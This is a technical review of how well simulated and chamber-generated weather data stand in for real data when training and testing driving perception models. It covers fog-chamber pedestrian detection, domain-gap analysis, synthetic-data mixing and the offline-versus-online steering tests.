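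The European project ROADVIEW recorded REHEARSE to help build models of sensor noise for simulators. It used both PAVIN and CARISSMA's outdoor track because their rain systems complement each other. The sensors were two lidars, a radar, an ordinary camera and a thermal camera. In *REHEARSE-3D*, Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues (2025) labelled 9.2 billion points from the outdoor part as rain, road, pedestrian or one of five other classes. The set has 143 sequences of about 300 scans, 61% of them in rain, recorded by day and by night with stationary sensors and objects.

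Mobile sprinklers covered up to 112 m of the track at 10 mm/h, but only 28 m at 50 mm/h. Wind made the rain uneven. At a nominal 10 mm/h, the measured rate varied between 8 and 14 mm/h over the first 80 m and fell below 2 mm/h farther away. The average still matched the nominal rate, but the rain's intensity varied along the path of a lidar pointed down the track.

### One hundred pedestrians in Cerema's fog

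A test facility used for certification has to give similar results each time. In *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, Cerema researchers Segonne and Duthon (2023) examined whether PAVIN does, using a detector's scores instead of the fog's physical properties. They had 100 people walk the same route through a street scene in the old building. Each person walked it twice in clear air, in fog with a target MOR of 23 m and in fog with a target MOR of 10 m, by day and again in darkness. The published analysis covers only the daytime recordings.

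They ran YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on the images and measured the area under its precision-recall curve, which is essentially average precision. A match required an IoU of 0.7.

| Pedestrians | Clear air | MOR 23 m | MOR 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 42 carrying nothing that changed their outline | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 25 with a small object | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
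| 33 with a large object | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

In the densest fog, with an MOR of 10 m, people disappeared from the camera image halfway down the chamber, so annotators had to label them using the thermal camera. Segonne and Duthon concluded that this fog was too dense for this kind of test and left it out of the rest of the study.

A large object, such as a snowboard or an open umbrella, lowered the score more than the 23 m fog did. Part of that drop comes from the labels, because the annotators drew each box around the person and the object together, so a detector that boxed only the person could fail the IoU test. When a match required an IoU of only 0.5, the score in clear air was 0.83 for people with large objects and 0.93 for people without them. Fog also had a smaller effect at that threshold, lowering the overall score from 0.90 to 0.85.

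The fog did not stay at exactly 23 m, so Segonne and Duthon also grouped the images by measured visibility:

| Measured visibility | Score |
|---|---|
| 19–21 m | 0.50 |
| 22 m | 0.54 |
| 23 m | 0.59 |
| 24–26 m | 0.64 |

They describe the effect of this drift as limited, since three-quarters of the images were within about 8% of the score at 23 m. That seems to understate it, because the score rose by 0.14 between the densest and thinnest groups, more than the 0.09 difference between clear air and fog overall. At 24 to 26 m it almost equalled the clear-air score. Some of the variation may come from which people happened to be walking when the fog thinned. Either way, a laboratory comparing two detectors on different days would have to correct for visibility or hold it within a metre or so.

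Segonne and Duthon next asked how many people such a test needs. They drew random groups of different sizes, 100 for each size, and measured how much the score varied between groups. The table gives the standard deviation as a share of the average score.

| People in group | Clear air | MOR 23 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.9% | 30.4% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| 15 | 7.8% | 9.5% |
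| 50 | 3.9% | 4.0% |

About 15 different people were enough to keep the deviation below 10%. Fifteen is a minimum, because 10% of 0.56 is still more than half of the 0.09 drop caused by the fog. More frames of the same people added little, and one image per second gave nearly the same score as 19 per second. Some current test standards use a single certified dummy, which avoids the variation between people but does not cover other body shapes or clothes.

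### Computed fog against chamber fog

Segonne and Duthon had images of the same people walking the same route in clear air, so they could add computed fog to those images and compare the results with real fog. They computed the fog using Koschmieder's law and distances from a stereo camera. With visibility set to the value measured at the time, the score was 0.50, compared with 0.56 in the chamber's fog, a difference of 10.7%. The difference was 7.8% for people carrying nothing and about 13% for those carrying objects.

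The chamber's fog lowered the score by 0.09 from its clear-air value, and the computed fog lowered it by 0.15, so the formula overstated the drop by about two-thirds. Segonne and Duthon suspect that the airlight value, which they estimated from the brightest 10% of pixels in each image, caused the error. The computed fog also looked thicker than the real fog.

Fixing the visibility at 23 m brought the score slightly closer, to 0.51. Segonne and Duthon take this as further evidence that the drift in visibility hardly matters. A simpler explanation is that visibility in the real fog averaged 21.8 m, so the fixed setting thinned the computed fog and offset some of its excess.

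This error makes a detector look worse than it is, which is safer than the opposite, but another scene or another way of estimating airlight could reverse the error. Many commercial simulators use the same formula, and Segonne and Duthon conclude that developers urgently need to check these simulators against measured data before anyone accepts simulated results as proof for certification. Their own check covers one detector, one street scene and one level of fog in daylight.

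### From the chamber to the road

A developer can use the same kind of recordings to calibrate a weather model. The chamber provides the same scene in clear air and in fog of known visibility, so the developer can adjust unknown quantities, such as airlight or the strength of the fog's laser echo, until the simulated data match the measured data. Bijelic and colleagues built their lidar fog model this way, and Hahner and colleagues found that the model helped detect cars in real outdoor fog, so at least some of the calibration carries over to the road.

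A model fitted to a chamber can also reproduce the chamber's faults. If the droplets are too small, the model will have the wrong balance between wavelengths, and if the sprinklers make the rain fall in pillars, the model may include them. An airlight value that fits fog under a 2.2 m ceiling may not fit fog under an open sky.

Several groups have compared artificial weather with natural weather by measuring the drops. Régnier and colleagues describe the drop sizes in CARISSMA's indoor rain as representative of natural rain, but those in its fog as unrepresentative of natural fog. The REHEARSE team compared its rain with measurements of natural rain and with the Marshall-Palmer distribution, a standard formula for the number of drops of each size, and found an approximate match. Such comparisons are necessary, but they do not show that a detector would score the same in artificial and natural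 weather.

Raisuddin and colleagues state that their sprinkler rain is closer to natural rain than computed rain is. They tested two programs that pick out the rain points in a lidar scan. At 50 mm/h, a simple filter that looks for isolated points reached an F1 score of 0.88 on computed rain but 0.32 on sprinkler rain. A trained network reached almost 1.00 on computed rain and 0.97 on sprinkler rain. They attribute the greater difficulty of detecting sprinkler rain to wind and other natural influences. The scores show that the two kinds of rain differ, but not which is closer to natural rain. Uneven sprinklers could produce the same result, and the experiment included no natural rain for comparison.

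Montalban and colleagues planned to record outdoors next, and Fadl and colleagues recommend comparing indoor data with real-world data. A direct test would be to put the same sensors and targets outside, next to a transmissometer and a disdrometer, and compare the scores with those from the chamber at matching visibility and drop size. This would be slow, because the team would have to wait for suitable weather, and dense fog is rare.

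## What the domain gap consists of and how training can reduce it

Segonne and Duthon's comparison of synthetic and real data is unusually well controlled, in that little except the fog differed. A rendered dataset usually differs from a real one in appearance (texture, noise and light), content (which objects occur, where and how often), labels and sensor effects, and a detector's score reflects all four at once.

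### Separating the four parts

Labels are the easiest part of the domain gap to isolate, because a program can relabel the same data. A simulator draws its box around the whole car, while a person labelling a lidar scan tends to fit the box to the visible points. In *Synth It Like KITTI*, Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025) made lidar scans in CARLA and labelled them twice, once with full-sized boxes and once with boxes shrunk to imitate human labelling. They shortened each box by 0.2 m plus a quarter of the difference between its length and the length covered by the points inside it, so a 4.5 m car with visible points along 3.5 m got a 4.05 m box. A detector trained with full-sized boxes reached an AP of 0.37 for moderately difficult cars in real KITTI scans, compared with 0.63 when trained with shrunk boxes.

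Both versions detected the cars about equally well, each with an AP of 0.81 for 2D boxes in the camera image. The 3D scores differed because a match required an IoU of 0.7, and a box 13% too large in every dimension has an IoU of only 0.69. Human labels also become scarcer with distance. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, found far more labelled pedestrians about 50 m away in synthetic images than in Cityscapes, because people struggle to draw boxes around such small figures.

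Marcus and colleagues also isolated the effect of car windows on lidar. Real laser pulses can pass through the glass, but those of CARLA's standard lidar stop at it. Letting the simulated pulses through raised AP on KITTI from 0.54 to 0.63. For cameras, Hagn added blur, colour fringes, noise and exposure control to rendered images, then tuned the settings with an optimiser. This raised a segmentation network's mean IoU on Cityscapes by about 7%. The optimiser used scores on labelled Cityscapes images, so the method might achieve less where no such labels exist.

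The content part of the domain gap is harder to isolate. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (Chen and Kuo, 2026) used digital twins, or 3D copies, of two road junctions watched by fixed lidars. The twins had no walking pedestrians and lacked clutter such as bollards and bins. On real frames from one junction, two thirds of the detector's confident pedestrian boxes were on such clutter. Hagn describes a synthetic dataset in which pedestrians stood on the pavement but never on the road. A network trained on it labelled the road under a pedestrian as pavement.

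Hagn also compared successive versions of two synthetic datasets and found that networks trained on versions with more person models recognised real people better. The best network came within 1% of a Cityscapes-trained network on people, but none came close over all classes. The number of images and the layout of the scenes also changed between versions, so the comparison can't show how much the extra person models contributed.

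Isolating the effect of appearance requires keeping every object and bounding box the same and changing only the pixels. *BodyBridge* (Azer and Flohr, 2026) did this with simulated pedestrians, and the choice of pixels changed a detector's AP by up to about 0.03. *Mind the domain gap* (Duc, Lai and colleagues, 2025) removed most differences in content and labels between real and simulated lidar scans by simulating the scans in a 3D model of the same street and using the same 12 classes for both.

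### Four scores instead of one

The standard measurement of the whole gap is to train one detector on synthetic data and another on real data, then test each on both. Marcus and colleagues report all four scores. Training and testing on KITTI gave an AP of 0.83, and the other three depended on how they simulated the data:

| Simulated data | Trained and tested on simulation | Trained on simulation, tested on KITTI | Trained on KITTI, tested on simulation |
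|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sized boxes | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Shrunk boxes | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Shrunk boxes, opaque windows | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Shrunk boxes, more exact scanner model | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| The same, with simulated return strength | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The full-sized boxes scored best in simulation and worst on KITTI, so a high score in simulation is little evidence of real-world performance. Replacing the real training data with the best simulated version lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.64. The last column gives the score of a detector trained on real data and tested on simulated scans. Detectors trained in CARLA scored about 0.90 on the same scans, so the cars are detectable, and difficult scenes alone would not explain a low score in that column.

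The gap can also differ depending on whether a detector is trained on real data and tested on simulated data, or the other way around. Simulated return strength hardly affected the KITTI-trained detector, but training on it lowered AP on KITTI from 0.64 to 0.56, apparently because the network learned a pattern in the simulated values that real scans lack. A developer therefore can't infer how well a simulated dataset will work for training from how well it works for testing, or vice versa.

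Comparing two simulators this way requires equal amounts of data and the same classes. In *SV2V-RSim*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut their dataset to the size of an older one, OPV2V. They then tested on the same real recordings and scored only cars, the only class labeled in OPV2V.

An average score can also hide differences between images. If one network has an IoU of 0.6 on every image and another alternates between 0.9 and 0.3, their averages are equal. Hagn therefore compares the distributions of per-image scores using the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other, which is 0.3 in this example. Six networks trained on Cityscapes from different random starting weights had almost identical distributions, so the measure is stable. However, two training sets that produce the same distribution of scores may not be equally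 realistic.

### What image distances miss

Researchers often want to measure realism without training a detector. The most common measure for images is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). A network trained to classify general photographs turns each image into a list of features, and the FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features in the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

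A lower FID means that the two sets of images are more similar. The kernel Inception distance (KID) compares the same kind of features without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. Neither measure uses the labels, so a set of images could have a low FID even if every bounding box were in the wrong place. Hagn found that a network trained on a dataset with a lower FID can do worse on real images than one trained on a dataset with a higher FID.

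Chen and Kuo's contest entry shows that synthetic lidar data can score well on realism without giving a detector what it needs. The contest scored synthetic frames by four distances to real frames. Their program divided the space around the sensor into cells 1 m wide and filled each with as many points as real scans have there on average. About 29% of the points came from the digital twin, and the program placed the rest at random inside the cells. The realism score rose from 0.589 to 0.947, close to the 0.949 that one set of real frames scored against another. A pedestrian made mostly of random points would have no recognisable shape, but the score would not reflect this because the four distances measure only where points are dense.

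The contest results also show how much of the gap remains. The final score was 0.6 × (mAP/0.7) + 0.4 × realism. Chen and Kuo won one track with 0.554 and came fifth in the other with 0.810. If realism was about 0.95 in both, their detectors, trained only on synthetic data, had an mAP of roughly 0.20 at one junction and 0.50 at the other.

### Correcting or randomizing the synthetic data

Most of Chen and Kuo's gains came from correcting the twins instead of changing the detector. For example, giving cars their real size and point density raised AP from about 0.56 to 0.63. To find such errors, a developer needs enough real data. Corrections of systematic differences typically kept between a quarter and three quarters of their validation gain on the test frames, but gains from choices that suited the few objects in a validation set did not carry over.

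Domain randomization needs less knowledge of the real site, but assumes that the real world falls within the range of random variations. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which more variation helped more than greater realism. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) reports, for example, that among warehouse detectors trained only on synthetic images, those trained on randomly generated pallets did best on photographs unlike the rest of the dataset. They still did worse than detectors trained on real images.

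### Aligning features

Feature alignment changes the network instead of the images. In the classic version, a second network, the domain classifier, tries to tell from the detector's internal features whether an image is real or synthetic. Training adjusts the detector to minimise

detection loss − λ × domain classifier's loss,

so the detector improves when it finds objects and when it leaves the classifier guessing. The weight λ sets the balance between the two aims. As *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) explains, the method requires labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones.

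Alignment assumes that matching features mean the same thing in both domains. This assumption is less safe for detecting objects than for classifying whole images. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a study in which the classic alignment method improved detectors only slightly, because objects fill a small part of each image and the method mostly matches backgrounds. Newer methods also align the features of individual objects.

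When synthetic data fills a coverage gap, the domain classifier can use the missing condition to tell synthetic images from real ones. If only the synthetic images contain fog, for example, the detector may learn to suppress the features that distinguish fog from clear air, including some that help it find a faint pedestrian. Unlabelled real images of fog would prevent this, but they are also scarce.

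### Translating renderings into realistic images

Image translation assumes that a generative model can change how a scene looks while leaving the labelled objects in place. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, trained such a model on pairs of real and rendered frames. To make the rendered frames, they used satellite positioning to locate each recorded drive in a digital twin of two Korean city districts, and replaced every labelled vehicle with the most similar 3D model in their library. The generative model learned to reconstruct each real image from its rendering, depth and object classes.

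The DETR3D detector, trained on translated images, reached 93% of the mAP it achieved with real images from the same districts. Training on the translated images plus real recordings from elsewhere gave a higher mAP than training on the local real images. That combined set was also larger, since the recordings from elsewhere contained 47,000 training frames and the local ones 24,000.

The detector was not trained on the local real images, but the generator was, and the team needed the vehicle labels for those images to build the pairs. The method therefore saves less real data than the 93% suggests. It could still save a lot if the generator works on new streets in the same districts, but it could not replace real data for a condition missing from the recordings.

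### The same pedestrians with different pixels

Azer and Flohr studied how translation changes pedestrians. A depth image gives the generator a person's outline, but a person walking towards the camera can have much the same outline as one walking away. With depth as the only control, nearby pedestrians faced the wrong way in 53% of the checked cases. BodyBridge adds a second control image that marks body parts by colour, which reduced the share to 16%.

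To measure the effect on a detector, Azer and Flohr added about 900 generated frames to real KITTI training images. They kept the frames and boxes the same in every version, changed only the pixels, and trained the detector six times per version. The table compares the results with training on real images alone. A joint counts as correct if a pose-estimation program finds it within half a torso length of its true position.

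| Control given to the generator | Correct joints, nearby pedestrians | Pedestrians the program could find | Change in AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and body parts (BodyBridge) | 81% | 49% | −0.010 |
| Direction of body surfaces | 74% | 39% | −0.011 |
| Depth | 67% | 50% | −0.014 |
| Edges | 49% | 21% | −0.023 |
| Skeleton | 60% | 32% | −0.026 |

Across all nine versions tested, those with more accurate poses generally did less harm, with a rank correlation of 0.81. None of the five versions in the table helped, and Azer and Flohr call the best result approximately neutral. They don't claim that pose errors caused the losses.

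Missing pedestrians could explain part of the pattern. The program found the fewest people in the two versions that did the most damage, so the generator may have erased some pedestrians there and left their boxes empty. Appearance also matters. In a separate comparison, training the generator partly on real video roughly halved the detector's loss without clearly changing pose accuracy.

Image distances would have been a poor guide here. When Azer and Flohr trained the body control on real video alone, with poses estimated by software, the image distance KID improved from 126 to 94, but the share of correct joints among nearby pedestrians fell from 81% to 69%. The people looked more like those in real photographs but matched the simulated scene less well. A team that translates images of pedestrians should therefore check that each person is still present and in the right pose before using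 the images for training.

### How much real data, and in what proportion

Mixing real and synthetic images relies on the synthetic ones adding useful variation and the real ones correcting their errors. How well this works depends partly on whether the synthetic images replace real ones or add to them. In Duc and colleagues' lidar experiments, performance held up with half real and half synthetic data. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) tested replacement on an easier task, spotting bubbles in an automated laboratory. With 2,240 training images in total, accuracy barely changed when a quarter were synthetic, was still above 99% when three quarters were, and fell markedly when all were.

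Other synthetic images are much poorer substitutes for real ones. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports an mAP of 0.69 with 86 real photographs. Adding 25% more images, all synthetic, lowered it to 0.63, and replacing half of the photographs with synthetic images lowered it to 0.37. Good additional images are more valuable when real data is scarce, but poor synthetic images don't help even then.

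Adding too many synthetic images can do harm even when the images are good enough to use. In *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026), the average error fell from 1.07 with real images alone to 0.99 with seven synthetic images for each real one. Beyond about 22 synthetic images for each real one, the error was higher than with real images alone, which may be because the synthetic images diluted the real data.

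*Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) avoids the dilution by setting the weight of the real data separately:

loss = α × loss on real images + (1 − α) × loss on synthetic images.

With α = 0.5, real images have half the influence regardless of how many synthetic images there are. At a fixed weight, detectors kept improving as the amount of synthetic data grew. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) uses evaluation results to learn a separate weight for each group of similar driving scenes. If the evaluation set has no foggy nights, those results give no direct reason to increase the weight of synthetic foggy-night scenes.

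Developers also need to evaluate on real images when choosing the ratio of synthetic to real training data. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) tested seven mixtures for a camera that records changes in brightness. Balanced mixtures did best on a validation set that was 47% synthetic, but on a fully real test set, scores rose roughly in line with the real share of the training data.

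The rationale for pre-training on synthetic data and then fine-tuning on real data is that most of what a network learns from the synthetic data remains useful and a short period of real training can correct the rest. Marcus and colleagues fine-tuned their CARLA-trained detectors on about 400 KITTI frames. The best detector's score rose from 0.64 to 0.82, close to the 0.83 from full real training, and the size of the simulated boxes no longer mattered. They did not report results for a detector trained on those 400 frames alone, so the contribution of the synthetic data is unknown. After fine-tuning on the full KITTI training set, scores ranged from 0.826 to 0.833, compared with 0.829 without synthetic data. Fine-tuning can also fail, as in the negative transfer that Mohamed and Huang measured with Clear2Fog.

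Adding a small amount of real data often helps a great deal, but Hofmeijer and colleagues describe the reason as an open question. Real images may stop the network from relying on artefacts of the synthetic ones. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real and synthetic data differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. A few real images might be enough to adjust those layers.

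Synthetic data help less as the amount of real data grows, as in the tests of Cosmos-Drive-Dreams. For a coverage gap, the amount that matters is probably the number of real examples of the missing condition. A fleet with millions of clear daytime frames may still benefit from synthetic images of pedestrians in fog at night if it has only a few hundred real examples.

### Good training data can be a bad test

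Marcus and colleagues got their highest final score, 0.833, by pre-training on the CARLA data with full-sized boxes. When they tested a KITTI-trained detector on the same data, it scored 0.44, about half its score on real scans. Fine-tuning had adapted the pre-trained detector to real boxes but did not change the simulated ones. Mixing real and synthetic training data and aligning features also change only the detector, so good results from these methods do not show that the synthetic data is a valid test set.

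Changing the data can improve a test, provided that the labels still fit. Hagn advises against using translated images for testing. Translating images to look like Cityscapes, for example, often adds the Mercedes star on the bonnet of the recording car. If a detector then makes an error, an engineer can't easily tell whether the detector or the altered image caused it. Hagn's simulated camera effects leave every object in place, but the results still depend on their settings. A little added noise improved the scores of networks trained on Cityscapes and on one synthetic dataset, but lowered the score of a network trained on A2D2. A test with poorly chosen noise settings could therefore favour the wrong network.

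Hagn also used rendered pedestrians to look for gaps in real training sets. Hagn trained a small classifier to predict, from a rendered person's size, distance, occlusion and contrast, whether a detector trained on synthetic images would detect them. The next step was to look for rendered people who were detectable according to the classifier but missed by a detector trained on real images. There were 23 such cases for a detector trained on CityPersons and 15 for one trained on EuroCity Persons. They included a man in traditional Arabian clothing and several people kneeling or sitting.

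Hagn attributes these misses to gaps in the training data, which is plausible for unusual clothes and poses. However, the classifier learned from a detector trained on rendered people, while the detectors under test had been trained only on real ones. They may therefore have missed some figures because of the rendering. Testing the same detectors on photographs of real people in similar clothes and poses would separate the two explanations.

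## Whether test results on synthetic data predict real test results

When a detector misses a rendered pedestrian, the developer wants to know whether it would also miss a real one in the same place. Most published comparisons instead test whether the detector's average score is similar on real and synthetic data, which is easier to establish.

### Scores, rankings and failures

Suppose a developer has paired real and synthetic images of 1,000 scenes, each with one pedestrian, and runs the same detector on both sets. The detector misses 50 pedestrians in the real images and 50 in the synthetic ones, but it misses the pedestrian in both versions of only 10 scenes.

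| | Missed in real image | Found in real image |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in synthetic image | 10 | 40 |
| Found in synthetic image | 40 | 910 |

The miss rate is 5% on both the real and the synthetic images, and the outcome is the same in 920 of the 1,000 scenes. But the synthetic test exposed only 10 of the 50 real misses, and its other 40 misses would lead engineers to investigate problems that the real images don't have. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, 2.5 would coincide on average, so the synthetic test gives some information about real failures, but the correlation between the two sets of outcomes is only 0.16.

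To state a failure rate, a developer needs the synthetic scores to match the real ones, but to choose between detectors, it is enough for both tests to rank them in the same order. If three detectors miss 5%, 8% and 12% of real pedestrians and 10%, 13% and 20% of synthetic ones, the synthetic scores are all wrong but the developer still picks the best detector. Finding particular weaknesses, or clearing a particular scene as safe, requires the detector to fail on the same scenes in both tests. A synthetic test can expose every real failure even when the scores disagree. For example, if a detector fails on 50 real scenes, and on the synthetic versions of those 50 and of 50 others, the test exposes every real failure although the synthetic miss rate is twice the real one.

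Segonne and Duthon found an 11% difference between a single detector's scores in computed fog and in chamber fog. With only one detector, their result can't show whether computed fog preserves the ranking of different detectors. Lindström and colleagues tested three detectors on reconstructed scenes, and the top two changed places, although their scores on the original frames had differed by only 0.01.

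### Steering errors on matched drives

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) compared real and simulated data using networks that predict a steering angle from camera images. Their real test video had 5,614 frames, all sunny. They could not rebuild its scenes in a simulator, so they simulated 100 random sunny drives and searched the video for the stretch with the most similar steering to each. For 92 of the drives, they found a stretch whose steering angles matched to within 2.5° on average.

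They added a third network in a longer study, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, which gives these results, converted here to degrees:

| Network | Average error on the real video | Average gap between real and simulated error | Pairs with a gap under 2.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.9° | 0.7° | 96% |
| Chauffeur | 1.4° | 2.0° | 66% |
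| Komanda | 1.0° | 0.6° | 97% |

Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that simulated data are a reliable alternative to real data for testing, because the average gap between simulated and real results was below 2.5° for every network. That limit is generous because it is well above the networks' own errors. Chauffeur's gap was larger than its average error on the real video. In every pair that exceeded the limit, Chauffeur did worse on the simulated images, perhaps because it had learned the texture of real ones. A developer who relied on the simulator would have underrated Chauffeur.

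The paired drives also match only in steering. The buildings, trees and traffic differ, so the experiment can't show whether a network fails at the same moments in both.

### Small errors that add up

Both studies mainly compared two ways of testing inside the simulator. In an offline test, the network predicts a steering angle for each image in a fixed sequence, so its errors don't affect the next image. In an online test, the network steers the simulated car, so each error changes the next camera image.

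In the 2021 study, Ul Haq and colleagues used 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of values from 32 parameters, including rain and snow. They accepted an offline result if the average error was below 2.5°, and an online result if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. They chose these limits to correspond to each other. A car travelling 2.5° off course at 30 km/h drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds.

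| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Chauffeur strayed too far in 72 scenarios, and the offline test flagged 15 of them, or 21%. It flagged 47% of Autumn's failures and 30% of Komanda's. The two cases in which a network passed only online were borderline, and the car would probably have drifted too far on a longer road. In the 2019 study, with 50 scenarios and two networks, the offline and online tests disagreed in 44% and 34% of cases, and the offline result was more favorable every time.

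Small errors accumulate. In one scenario, the network's error stayed below 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. At 30 km/h, a constant 1° error in heading would cause about that much drift in ten seconds. Errors of 1° that alternate between left and right would largely cancel out, but the average absolute error is the same in both cases.

Object detectors probably have a similar problem. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 of the 100 frames in which she is visible, its recall is 0.90 whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. Tracking software can bridge scattered misses, but at ten frames a second, ten consecutive misses mean the car loses her for a full second.

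Ul Haq and colleagues also searched for conditions in which offline testing alone would be enough. None of the rules they found predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The rules also differed between networks, so a rule that works for one may not work for another.

These failure rates should not be read as estimates for real roads, because the networks were trained on a sunny video and then tested in simulated snow and rain. Each network failed online in at least 80% of scenarios. The online and offline tests both used simulated images, so the results show how much an offline test can miss, but not how closely simulated driving results match real ones.

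### A model car and its digital twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared online tests in a simulator and on a physical car. They used a 1:16 scale electric car on a closed track, a simulated copy of both, and three lane-keeping networks. They matched the simulated camera's field of view, aperture, focal length and sensor size to those of the real camera.

The networks predicted statistically indistinguishable steering angles in the two settings, but the cars' paths and the networks' uncertainty differed significantly. To measure uncertainty, the team ran each image through a network repeatedly, switching off random parts of the network each time, and recorded how much the predicted angle varied.

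The team then tried to make the networks fail by altering the camera images. Image corruptions caused more frequent and more severe failures in the physical car than in simulation, but the physical car was more robust to adversarial changes, which an attacker designs to fool a network. The simulator therefore underestimated failures from corruptions and overestimated those from adversarial changes, so no single correction factor could fix both. The corruption result is more worrying for a developer interested in bad weather, because fog and rain also degrade images without an attacker's involvement.

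The physical car could not record its position in the lane, so Stocco and colleagues used another network, trained on simulated images translated to look real, to estimate it from the camera images. Some of the difference between the paths may come from errors in those estimates. The experiment also had no traffic or pedestrians, and a toy car is lighter and slower than a real one.

The simulator was still useful for deciding what to test physically. The team could halve the number of physical tests by concentrating on the conditions in which the networks were most uncertain in simulation. A simulator can help choose tests even if the simulated failure rate is inaccurate, as long as real failures tend to occur where simulated uncertainty is high.

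### One event, staged three times

Traffic events are harder to copy than a closed track with no traffic, because two videos labelled "cut-in" can differ in the road, the speeds and the moment when the other car moves over. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, controlled for this by creating three versions of the same event. They started with a synthetic video of a dangerous event and used a vision-language model to record its defining properties, such as the road layout, each participant's role, their relative motion and who passed first. They then rebuilt the event in CARLA, staged it on a closed proving ground, and checked that each version kept those properties.

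They did this for two events, a car cutting in and a vulnerable road user crossing the road. Three driving models, which describe the scene in words and plan a path, received the videos. The overall score runs from 0 to 1. Correct descriptions and a suitable path count for 30% each, strict recognition of the main hazard for 20%, and valid output and sustained braking for 10% each. Applying these weights to the published components gives the following scores:

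| Event | Model | Synthetic video | CARLA | Proving ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | Alpamayo-R1 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Cut-in | OpenEMMA | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Cut-in | LLaViDA | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Crossing | Alpamayo-R1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Crossing | OpenEMMA | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Crossing | LLaViDA | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The average score across the models and both events was 0.259 on synthetic video, 0.291 in CARLA and 0.325 on the proving ground, but the order depended on the event. For the cut-in, the models scored highest in CARLA (0.340) and lowest on the proving ground (0.275), whereas for the crossing they scored highest on the proving ground (0.374). Feng and colleagues suggest that CARLA's tidy lane markings make a cut-in easier to see, while a crossing depends more on real texture and movement, but they did not test this explanation.

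They also report that the models ranked the same in both events, with Alpamayo-R1 first, OpenEMMA second and LLaViDA third, but that is true only after averaging over the three kinds of video. Alpamayo-R1 beat OpenEMMA in both events in CARLA but lost to it in both on the proving ground. A developer who chose between them using the CARLA results would have picked the one that did worse with real cameras.

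Failures in CARLA also matched poorly with failures on the proving ground. The study records whether each model responded to the danger with sustained braking, and the two settings produced the same result in two of the six combinations of model and event. In three of the other four, the model failed to brake in CARLA but braked on the proving ground.

These results rest on very little data. Each domain has one staged version of each event, and most of the path scores are multiples of one ninth, which suggests about nine moments per clip. One changed answer could therefore move a model's overall score by about 0.03. For the crossing, the gap between the two leading models in CARLA was smaller than 0.03, but their other gaps in CARLA and on the proving ground were several times larger.

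### The same output from different evidence

In the example of the 1,000 scenes, the developer compared each real image with its own synthetic counterpart. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) proposed measures of this kind, which they called instance-level, safety-aware fidelity. "Instance-level" means that the comparison is made for every pair instead of for the average. Safety matters as well because a pedestrian's box that is missing from the synthetic image could hide a collision, whereas one that lies 5 pixels further left could not.

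Even when a model gives the same output for a real image and its synthetic counterpart, it may have reached that output in different ways. A steering network might follow the lane markings in the real image and an odd pattern in the sky in the synthetic one, and output the same angle for both. The developer would wrongly conclude that the network can follow lane markings in that scene. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues try to detect such cases in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026).

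Their method looks for the smallest change to an image that shifts the model's output by a set amount. Starting from the image x, a program adjusts the pixels of a copy x′ to reduce

(s(x′) − s(x) − δ)² + w × mean|x′ − x| + λ × roughness of x′,

where s is the model's output summarised as one number, such as the steering value, and δ is the desired shift, 0.1 up or down. The first term pushes the output towards its target, the second keeps the change small, and the third discourages scattered specks. The program takes 60 or 80 steps and keeps the smallest change that achieved at least 80% of the shift.

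The size of the change at each pixel forms a map of the evidence the model relies on. If a slight change to the lane markings moves the steering, the map is bright there. The team makes one map for each image in a pair, averages each map over a 16 × 16 grid, and takes the mean squared difference between the two, called the evidence distance. A second version averages the maps over classes such as road, building and pole, which helps an engineer see what changed.

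Safaei and colleagues used 96 real KITTI frames from three drives. Ten image generators, trained to imitate Virtual KITTI 2, each produced a synthetic counterpart for every frame. Three fixed perception models then processed the images, one predicting a steering angle, one marking the drivable area and one marking lane lines. This gave 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 cases. In 426 of them (14.8%), the image and the output ranked as good matches but the evidence ranked as a poor one.

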